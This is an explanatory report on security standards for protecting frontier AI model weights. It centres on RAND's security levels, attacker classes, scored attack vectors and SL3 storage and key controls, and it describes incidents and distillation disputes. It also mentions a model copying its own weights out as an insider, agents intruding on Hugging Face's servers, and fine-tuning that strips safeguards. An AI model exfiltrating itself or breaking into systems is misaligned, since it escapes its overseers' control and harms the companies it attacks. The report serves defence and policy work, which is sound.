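# Security standards for the weights of frontier AI models

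## What model weights are and where they can be stolen

The weights, or parameters, of an AI model are the numbers that training produces. A language model begins as a very large collection of random numbers. Training software feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers a little to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the result is a file containing the adjusted numbers. To answer a question, a computer turns the question into numbers, runs them through the weights layer by layer, and converts the result back into text. Engineers call this process inference.

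Frontier models are those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The companies that develop them mostly keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. To prevent this, security standards for weights set out which attackers a developer should be able to stop, what safeguards that takes, and how an outsider could check. The five security levels defined by RAND, a US research organisation, are a common reference point. They range from defence against amateurs to defence against leading states.

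The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. A model with one trillion parameters takes up one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each. One byte can distinguish 256 values and two bytes 65,536, so the larger file records each weight more precisely. Developers often train in the larger format and then round the weights to the smaller one for inference to save memory. A thief can do the same to shrink the file before moving it. Either version fits on a portable drive. Over a network, the time a thief needs depends on how much data the developer allows out, which is why some standards cap that amount.

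### Why a copy is worth stealing

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries. RAND, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), says that in some cases, though not all, the weights could let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, slightly overstates the case when it says that getting hold of the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". A thief still needs software that matches the model's design and enough accelerators (the specialised chips that do the arithmetic) to hold the model. The stolen file also contains neither the training data nor the know-how for building a successor.

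The advantage of stealing weights is also temporary. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, on prominent benchmarks. On that estimate, a thief gains a lead of months over what is freely available. That may be enough for a criminal group or a state that wants one particular capability now.

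A developer also loses oversight of a stolen copy. A company that runs its model on its own servers can see requests and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, closed accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. A developer can do neither when a thief runs the model on their own machines. If the thief publishes the weights, hosting sites can delete the file, but people who have already downloaded it will still have it.

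A frontier model refuses to help with a weapon largely because its developer trained it to, and many such safeguards are stored in the weights, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. Further training can remove them with little compute. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each large table of them. For a table of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, or 100 million numbers, a rank-16 correction consists of two strips of 10,000 by 16. Together they hold 320,000 numbers, about a third of one per cent of the table. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) warned that such techniques can remove a model's guardrails while preserving its overall performance, and that researchers had no safety training that withstood them.

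Some evidence points the other way. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities. They also cite OpenAI's report that its open-weight gpt-oss models stayed below its high capability thresholds even after adversarial fine-tuning. A thief cannot unlock knowledge that the weights do not contain. But OpenAI prepared those models for public release, whereas the developer of a closed model has less reason to leave dangerous knowledge out because it can rely on filters and monitoring outside the model, which do not protect stolen weights.

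### From the training run to the research copy

Encryption can protect data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in memory, while a processor works on it). The first two are routine across the computer industry. Protection in use, called confidential computing, requires special hardware. Encryption keeps someone who steals a disk from reading it, but it doesn't stop someone whose account has permission to read the file, because the system decrypts the file for them.

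During training, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of accelerators and change at every step. The software periodically saves a snapshot, called a checkpoint, to disk so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. A long run produces many checkpoints, and the late ones are working models only slightly worse than the final product. Each checkpoint usually also holds the training software's running statistics, which can make it several times as large as the weights alone. The researchers in charge of the run, the engineers who maintain the cluster, and any automated job that runs under their accounts can typically read the checkpoints. Disk encryption can cover the checkpoints, but traffic between accelerators inside the cluster is often left unencrypted for speed, and the weights in memory are ordinarily unencrypted too.

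The finished weights go into a storage system with backups, often run by a cloud provider. Encryption at rest is standard, so access depends on who holds the keys and who has read permission. Administrators who can grant permissions also count as having access, even if they have never opened the file. If the cloud provider manages the keys, some of its staff may too.

The developer sends copies of the weights from storage to the data centres that serve customers. Other companies own some of these data centres. Encryption protects the weights well in transit, but they are more vulnerable at the service that sends the file, the service that receives it, and in any temporary copy that either service leaves on a disk. Each additional site has its own administrators, building staff and equipment suppliers, so serving a model from more sites gives the developer more to defend.

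At the data centre, a server decrypts the file and loads the weights into accelerator memory. If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes, a one-terabyte model needs at least six of them. The weights normally stay unencrypted in this memory while the model is in service, because the chip has to multiply the actual numbers. An intruder who controls the server's operating system or a dishonest administrator may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Customers only send prompts and receive answers. The inference service must read the weights but has no reason to send them anywhere, so a large outward flow of data from the server is a useful warning sign.

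Research copies are easier to overlook. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion essay on models that companies use internally, lists several kinds. "Helpful-only" versions have no trained-in safeguards, and staff use them to test what a model can do. "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour. Other variants, for vetted specialists, are more permissive about security work. A helpful-only copy may be worth more to a thief than the public product, because the developer has already removed the refusals. Researchers who retrain a model or study its internals also need the weights themselves, while customers need only an interface. Disk and network encryption can protect these copies like any others, but it doesn't stop anyone who has permission to experiment on them, and the weights are usually unencrypted while an experiment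 runs. The essay's recommendation seems right. Companies should inventory all their internal models so that they don't lose track of copies they need to protect, and give stronger protection to any model that poses more risk than their leading public one.

The same essay raises the possibility that a model could act as an insider and copy its own weights out. This is less remote in 2026, because CBS News reports that OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A list of who can reach the weights should therefore include any agent with access to internal storage, as well as the staff.

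### Theft, unauthorised use and imitation

Press reports use the word "stolen" for three different events, and the defences against them differ. Theft of weights means someone outside the developer's control gets a copy of the numbers. This usually happens through exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of a system.

An attacker can use a model without authorisation and without copying its weights. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service and logged more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them scans for reachable models, attempts with stolen access keys or searches for exposed configuration files. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes what one group of operators sent to the decoy. They sent the complete instructions for an agent that was to break into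 other systems, for up to 100,000 steps, while the model's owner paid for the computing. Symantec's researchers refer to "the stolen model", but no weights were taken. The owner of a hijacked model can end the abuse by closing the server or cancelling the key, but neither step would stop someone from running stolen weights elsewhere.

A company can imitate a model without taking its weights. In distillation, it collects a strong model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. The new weights have some of the original's abilities. They lack its safeguards, as Meserole (2026) told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *The AI Security Landscape*, testifying for the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Distillation is at the centre of the current dispute between the United States and China. In September 2026 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI accused Chinese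 companies of distilling American models, according to *Agencies Warn Of Chinese AI Cos. Targeting US Models* (Weld, 2026). *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (International Business Times UK, 2026) put the number of companies at six. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. These accusations concern outputs and are not evidence that anyone has taken weights. Even the tightest control on copying weight files would not have stopped the distillation they describe.

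Some attacks fall between imitating a model and stealing it. They use the model's public interface to work out facts about the model itself, including from logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next word. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats these attacks separately from exfiltration. This makes sense for a security standard because the remedy is to limit what the interface reveals, and securing the storage system does not help.

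### The public record

Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. They noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

Later reporting is less definite than "none confirmed". Around the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. His request suggests that the companies disclose little. Alper's Reuters story on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, said that few cases of weight theft are known, which leaves open whether anyone has established a case. In October, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket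 out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) covered the prosecution of an OpenAI engineer, but a charge does not by itself confirm that any weights left the company.

An older breach at OpenAI shows how long such events can go unreported. In early 2023 a hacker got into the company's internal messaging and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023, and the New York Times made it public in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to a Reuters summary in Carrier Management (2024). Verdict adds that no customer or partner information was lost and that executives believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. As far as anyone has reported, the breach exposed ideas but no weights. However, the account rests on two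 unnamed people and took about fifteen months to become public, so a lack of public reports is weak evidence that nothing has happened.

In the best-documented recent case, a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on the day it was announced in April 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies so that they could repair their defences first. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that the group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed where the model was located. They based the guess on details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, and the group still had access when Bloomberg published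 its report. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

The group gained use of Claude Mythos, a restricted model, and the breach may also have exposed a number of Anthropic's other proprietary models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which also cites Bloomberg. The accounts describe people running Mythos, not copying it, and running a model does not require holding its weights. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own systems, though it was still investigating at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). One security executive told Fortune that if a random forum had got in, China already had. That is a guess, and even if it is correct, it concerns access to the model, not possession of its weights. The case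 shows that unauthorized people can use a contractor's login to get around a list of approved users, and contractors' logins matter just as much where weights are stored.

### Results and measures

Rules against weight theft can be outcome-based or prescriptive. An outcome-based requirement states the result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, Anthropic's early safety policy committed the company to hardening security until "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights". A prescriptive requirement names the measure. It might require binary allowlisting, which means running only programs from an approved list, on every machine that stores weights. An inspector can check the list quickly, but checking Anthropic's commitment requires estimating what attackers could do.

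## RAND's five security levels and the attacks behind them

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, introduced the five security levels, and later standards use its vocabulary. Each level has a definition, which names the attackers that a system should be able to stop, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum safeguards (security controls) such a system needs. A company could put every listed control in place and still not meet the definition, for instance because nobody reads the alerts. It could also meet the definition with different controls.

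The report draws on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, industry security professionals, independent AI experts and two insider-threat specialists. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways of getting at weights and estimated how likely each class was to succeed at each. RAND used these estimates to help decide which controls belong to which level.

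### Five classes of attacker

RAND groups attack operations into operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5, by their staff, skill, time, money and existing infrastructure. Security level 1 (SL1) defends against OC1, SL2 against OC2, and so on.

| Class | Comparable operation | Typical attackers | The matching level, in RAND's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
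| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
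| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

The budget covers a single operation and excludes a state's earlier investments, such as existing taps on communication cables or a stock of unpublished software flaws. A $10 million operation can therefore draw on investments many times that size.

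Each class describes a kind of operation, and one organisation can run several kinds. The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 therefore depends less on which states are hostile than on how highly they prioritise its model as a target. RAND also describes the higher levels more cautiously. For SL5, it states only what someone could "plausibly" claim, and it doesn't promise that any level will stop every attempt.

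The benchmarks are cumulative. SL1 consists largely of measures that modern platforms and cloud providers already supply, such as two-factor login, an access log and best-effort encryption of the weights. SL2 applies good industry practice across the whole company, which includes keeping weights off laptops, putting encryption keys in a key management system and getting outside security reviews. RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but the benchmarks do not cover them until SL3. From SL4 on, RAND no longer trusts software alone at critical points and wants the safeguards built into hardware. SL5 was not achievable in 2024, when RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. It gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take.

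### Thirty-eight attack vectors

An attack vector is a distinct way of getting closer to the weights. RAND lists 38 in nine categories. It included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that have never become public.

The first category is running unauthorised code on the developer's machines, usually through a software flaw. The most useful flaws are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not repaired. Attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. An attacker can also compromise a legitimate user's credentials. An intruder got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving staff with tailored messages. Criminals can reportedly pay $400 a month for a phishing service that defeats second-factor logins.

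Some attackers undermine the access control system. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. Others bypass the main security system by finding an unguarded copy of the data. A thief stole a laptop from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept records on 17.5 million people on it. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a forgotten checkpoint or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted.

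The AI-specific category covers flaws in machine-learning software and chips, and attacks through the model's own interface. LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a graphics chip's memory, possibly including weights. Researchers with ordinary customer access recovered the embedding matrices (the tables that link pieces of text to numbers) of several OpenAI models. RAND also includes distillation in this category, although it doesn't take any weights.

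Another of RAND's categories, "nontrivial access to data or networks", includes eavesdropping, side channels and attacks on networks that have no internet connection. The security company ESET identified 17 malware frameworks that reached such isolated networks on USB devices over 15 years. Isolation also fails by accident. One of RAND's experts estimated that unintended communication occurs on classified networks about 300 times a year. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as its power use or radio emissions. Researchers have used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside the room where the computer was. Many experts think side channels are too slow to extract the weights themselves, but a decryption key is much smaller and may be all an attacker needs.

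Physical attacks range from cheap intrusions to overwhelming force. Attackers posing as night cleaners installed keystroke recorders at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, and soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. Supply chain attacks reach the developer through something it buys or borrows. In 2024, a common Linux tool for remote login was found to contain a backdoor that an open-source maintainer had unknowingly added.

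Human intelligence, the last category, works through people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her objections to American policy in Central America, and she spied for it from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal who they work for. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open, or should slow down, may believe they are helping that cause.

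RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives every vector a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. One vector from each category shows the pattern:

| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code (4) | Individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Existing credentials (4) | Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Secret material that undermines a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
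| Bypassing security (3) | Less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Data or networks (3) | Isolated networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Code from third parties | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

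The categories are mostly separate routes to the same file, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. An attacker could steal the weights from an unguarded backup even if the company's software security were excellent.

Almost all of RAND's evidence comes from banks, governments and software companies. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading AI model, arguably two, and cites press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. RAND's examples are good evidence that these attacks work against organisations that try hard to prevent them, but weaker evidence of how often anyone uses them to try to steal weights.

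### From scores to levels

A score of 1 means that one operation against an average technology company with SL1 protections has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point raises this range by 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means a chance of more than 80%. For attacks that defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the target has that defence. They also had to consider whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

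An attack counts as successful if it opens a path towards the weights, even if several more steps remain. A flaw that lets an attacker run code on a random office computer with no useful permissions does not count.

RAND used these scores to help sort controls into security levels. It placed each control against an attack in the lowest level whose class of attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Planting a trained candidate in a job at the company scores 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 from OC1 to OC5, so controls against it start at SL4. Reaching an isolated network scores 2 at OC3, so controls against that start at SL3.

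Across the whole table, ten vectors pass the threshold at OC1, five more at OC2, fourteen at OC3, eight at OC4 and one at OC5. The step to SL3 adds the most vectors, including bribery, extortion and direct physical access, while the step to SL5 adds only military takeover. The rule therefore explains very little of why SL5 is so much stricter than SL4, and RAND doesn't claim that it explains more. RAND also considered how controls interact and how much redundancy a system needs, and it settled the benchmarks through repeated consultation with the experts.

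RAND's text says that eight vectors are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. They appear to be these:

- intentional backdoors in access control products
- reconstructing weights from a model's answers
- side channels
- defeating cameras and electronic locks
- penetrating protected hardware
- armed break-ins
- planting candidates
- using investments or legal pressure against the company itself

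Military takeover also fits that description, which makes nine such attacks in the table. The text's count probably includes only the attacks open to both OC4 and OC5. Anyone who builds a checklist from the text alone will be one attack short.

"Likely infeasible" can mean a chance of almost 20%. An attack that works 15% of the time gets a score of 1 and calls for no control under the sorting rule. But if ten attackers try it independently, the chance that all ten fail is 0.85^10, or about 20%, so at least one succeeds about 80% of the time. RAND notes that many attempts raise the overall likelihood of success, but the sorting rule doesn't adjust for this.

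Real attempts are rarely independent. If a break-in fails because the company has repaired its servers, nine more attempts through the same flaw will fail too. Attempts by ten groups that each approach a different employee are closer to independent. The scores can also overstate the chance of theft, because one success is seldom enough to get the weights. An attacker who needs three separate steps, each with a 70% chance, completes all of them only about 34% of the time. The scores help a defender decide which attacks to take seriously, but they don't measure how likely a theft is.

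### Where the experts agreed

The numbers are less exact than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of scores. RAND describes the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as mathematical averages. It overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the claim, for instance if the expert called an attack impossible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

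Experts differed relatively little on ordinary cyberattacks (software flaws, stolen credentials, broken or bypassed access control), and they generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk and deserve a lot of effort. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, supply chains and human intelligence. Side channels and access to zero-days at scale, which means holding dozens of unpublished flaws at once instead of one or two, were especially divisive. An attacker with fifty zero-days can defeat monitoring software and several layers of defence in turn, which is why RAND asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An expert who doubts that such attackers exist will think most of those layers are a waste of money.

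The experts mainly agreed that nobody knows how feasible AI-specific attacks are. Their estimates of how hard it is to extract weights through a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The scores of 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5 are a midpoint between these conflicting estimates.

Experts also agreed more about weak attackers than about strong ones, and the same was true of the defences against them. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for defence against states. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

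RAND suspects that its estimates are too low for such attackers. Many state operations run for years before anyone finds them, and several national security experts said that the vast majority of the operations they knew of had never become public. The analysis also assumes a foreign state acting in secret, so the scores understate the threat to a company whose own government is willing to use its powers against it.

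### One scale for different attackers

Putting all attackers on a single scale makes the framework easy to use but less accurate. By definition, each class can do everything that the classes below it can. OC3 includes both criminal groups, which have skilled hackers but no access to the building, and disgruntled researchers, who have access but may not be able to write an exploit. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, and it scored each vector by the most capable member of the class. The OC3 column therefore describes a composite attacker with a criminal gang's ability to find zero-days and a senior employee's access.

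The SL3 benchmark combines controls against hackers with controls against a company's own staff. This does no harm to a company that wants protection against both, but it is less helpful to one that has to choose what to do first. Two developers could both be halfway to SL3 with almost no protections in common, if one were strong against hackers and the other against its own staff.

A larger gap is that the scores assume a target at SL1, an ordinary technology company. The table doesn't score the same attacks against a company at SL3 or SL4. The claim that SL3 "can likely thwart" OC3 rests on the experts' judgement of the benchmark as a whole. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), partly closes this gap. Experts rated both the attacks and how far defences could mitigate them, and the report compares the two ratings to find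 levels that were too weak or too strong. Those ratings are also opinions, and they concern research knowledge instead of weights.

### What AI does to the scores

RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and rated which attacks each could feasibly carry out in 2024. An AI agent that can search for flaws and move through a network changes what attackers can do with a given budget. If one person with $10,000 and a capable model can do what used to take ten professionals, the operation still counts as OC2 by budget and staff but succeeds as often as an OC3 operation. SL2 would then no longer protect against the OC2 attackers it is meant to stop.

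RAND foresaw part of this. It expected spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to one person) to be among the first attacks that AI would improve. It also marked seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and all five AI-specific attacks. It did not mark discovering zero-days or expanding access inside a network.

Those omissions look doubtful in 2026, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic has restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can carry out a real intrusion, though these agents had a leading developer's models and computing power. The operators who sent break-in instructions to Symantec's decoy were closer to ordinary criminals. They meant the model's owner to pay for running their attack, so a budget limit is also a poor measure of an attacker's means. Because they sent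 the instructions to a decoy, we don't know whether the attack would have worked.

These cases make it likely that weaker attackers can do more than they could in 2024, but they do not show how much more. Under RAND's rule, the size of the increase matters more for some vectors than for others. Finding individual zero-days scores 1 at OC1 and 2 at OC2. If AI raised the OC2 score from 2 to 4, attacks would succeed about twice as often or more, but no control would change level because the score was already above 1. Zero-days at scale score 1 at OC2. A one-point rise there would move the controls against them from SL3 down to SL2, and companies at SL2 are not prepared for that. Anyone updating the framework should look first at scores of 1 for digital attacks.

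AI helps less with much of what sets states apart, because it does not supply legal cover, interception of communication networks, trained agents to place in jobs or armed teams. Of the eight vectors that become available at OC4, better software seems most likely to help attackers defeat cameras and electronic locks and reconstruct weights from a model's answers. The differences between OC1, OC2 and OC3 are therefore likely to shrink sooner than the difference between OC3 and OC4. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the net effect also depends on which side moves faster.

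The one later set of ratings available for comparison comes from a May 2025 workshop, where experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply chain attacks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. In 2024, amateurs scored 1 on attacks through third-party code. The comparison is rough because the panel, rating method and target all differed, and the high rating was attributed to how easily anyone can exploit open-source software, not to AI. Even so, it suggests that a score of 1 from 2024 is not safe to rely on.

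### Guidelines, not a compliance regime

RAND says that its benchmarks "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. In its press release, RAND also described them as guidelines, not requirements. The levels don't specify how much protection a particular model needs, which depends on what the model can do and whether others can get the same capability elsewhere.

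*Securing AI Model Weights* warns that a company can follow every instruction in a very flexible framework and still be insecure, while a very prescriptive framework can draw attention to a fixed list and away from the company's own weak points. The report sets its benchmarks nearer the prescriptive end because frontier models have a lot in common, and because companies left to set their own targets can reach very different ideas of what good security means.

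The caveat matters when a policy or law uses RAND's labels. An inspector can check whether the SL3 controls are in place, but whether those controls would stop a criminal syndicate is a separate judgement. RAND's scores do not settle it, because they were made for an average company in 2024. A rule that cites a level should specify whether it means the definition or the benchmark.

### Why research insights are harder to contain

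RAND's levels for weights rely on the fact that the weights are a large file and a company can decide where to keep it. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper, are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. They can also be small enough to leak despite a limit on outbound data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism at the core of today's language models, an idea compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

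Weights and training methods also differ in what a thief gains. Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately. A stolen training method is of little use without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, but a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it trains from then on. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a good method can greatly reduce the hardware a rival needs.

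The 2026 report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. It lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and recruiting or questioning former employees. The new levels supplement those for weights, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company may still aim for different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights, if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

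The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At ISL2, staff informally share information only with the teams that need it. By ISL4, the compartments have separate encryption, and staff face limits on travel and remote work. ISL5 includes living quarters on site and a ban on working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered the strictest physical measures essential, while some from commercial security doubted that they were worthwhile. Few disputed that such rules would disrupt researchers' work, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams.

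## Storage and access control at Security Level 3

RAND designed Security Level 3 (SL3) to stop organised criminals and a company's own staff from stealing model weights. Much of the work of reaching it is deciding how many copies of the weights exist and who can open them, and enforcing those decisions. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 security controls for reaching the level, adapted from the US government's general catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, to counter 31 attack vectors. RAND designed the controls so that a company can introduce them in stages within six to twelve months.

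NIST wrote SP 800-53 for any kind of computer system, so many of its controls leave details for each organisation to fill in. One control requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation choose which actions. A version adapted for weights could specify them, such as copying a checkpoint out of central storage or changing the code that reads it, which would give inspectors a definite requirement to check.

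RAND's summary of the new report gives totals but doesn't list the individual controls, so the details of the measures come from RAND's 2024 benchmarks for SL1 to SL3. The 2026 list may set some of them differently. RAND's design target for implementation is six to twelve months. A company that already meets SL2 has much less to do in that time than one whose researchers load weights directly into their own tools.

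### From 30 attack vectors to 31

An SL3 system has to stop attackers in classes OC1 to OC3. According to the text of RAND's 2024 report, 30 of the 38 attack vectors are feasible for those classes, but its table of scores gives 29. The 2026 total is 31 vectors, which RAND calls "high-feasibility" but does not name in the summary.

The simplest explanation is that RAND kept its old list and moved one or two attack vectors down from SL4, perhaps because AI has made them easier. One candidate is defeating cameras and electronic locks. RAND may also have split one vector in two, or included one of the six it added in its work on research insights.

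The label makes the comparison harder because the 2024 rule counted attacks with a chance of success as low as 20 to 40%, which few people would call high. If RAND has raised the threshold, the two lists could have similar totals but include rather different attacks. A company that based its defences on the 2024 table should compare the lists line by line.

### Fewer copies on dedicated machines

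A company has to find every copy of its model weights before it can protect them all. RAND's list of controls includes a central inventory of "production" models. This is too narrow because it leaves out checkpoints and research versions. A useful inventory would record where each copy is, who can read it and when the company will delete it.

At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may make untracked copies of the weights, as long as the company either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches the network for them. At SL3, the weights exist only in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and production. If the company needs a new copy, for instance to open a data centre, several people must approve that specific copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

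RAND's list calls for companies to back up their weights regularly, which protects against loss and sabotage but gives thieves another target. Backups therefore belong in the inventory and need the same protection as the original. Old disks do too, because a disk from a checkpoint server may still hold a working model. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* includes tracking retired hardware from hand to hand until someone destroys it.

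The machines that store weights should do nothing else. If a server also runs a less secure program, an attacker can break into that program and then look for the weights. RAND rules out sharing a machine with less secure uses or with other organisations, although cloud providers commonly put several customers on one machine.

A dedicated machine is also easier to watch, because it runs few programs and an unfamiliar one stands out. RAND wants the company to keep a read-only reference copy of all the software that protects the weights and frequently compare the software in use with it. A mismatch may result from a break-in or an honest mistake, and the company needs to fix it either way. Production systems must install critical security updates within seven days, whereas SL2 allows 21 days for security updates.

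Security Level 3 also requires every path from a public space to the servers to pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards look for intruders about once an hour, and staff search for planted devices about once a month. At Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, intruders posing as cleaners installed keystroke recorders. Under these rules they would have had to get past the checkpoints, but their devices could still have worked for several weeks between searches. RAND's baseline controls include keeping camera footage and entry logs for 90 days, so a company that discovers a theft after four months may have no footage of it.

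### Keys in separate hardware

RAND asks for encryption with keys of at least 128 bits at SL1 and 256 bits at SL2. The difference hardly matters against criminals, because nobody can find even a 128-bit key by trying every possibility. Where the key is stored matters far more. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so encrypting the weights leaves 32 bytes to guard instead of terabytes, provided the key is stored separately from the weights.

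RAND therefore wants keys in a key management system at SL2. At SL3 the machines that hold the keys must be as separate from other uses as the machines that hold the weights. A common way to do this uses a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that creates a master key and never releases it:

1. The storage server encrypts the weights with a data key.
2. The HSM encrypts the data key with its master key, and the server stores the encrypted data key next to the weights.
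3. When an inference server needs the weights, it proves its identity and sends the encrypted data key to the key management system.
4. The system checks the server's permission, has the HSM decrypt the data key, returns it and records the request.

This arrangement lets the company lock every stored copy at once by disabling the master key. It does not protect the weights once they are in the inference server's memory. The list of people with access should include the administrators of the key management system.

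*AI Security Priorities* proposes going further, with hardware that keeps custody of the weights themselves. It argues that this could make theft substantially harder but would not be a complete solution. Unlike HSMs for keys, which are ordinary commercial products, hardware custody of a frontier model's weights is still a proposal.

### Who can reach the weights

RAND's SL3 benchmark limits how many people may have each type of access to the weights. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights through a system that restricts what comes out, at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them.

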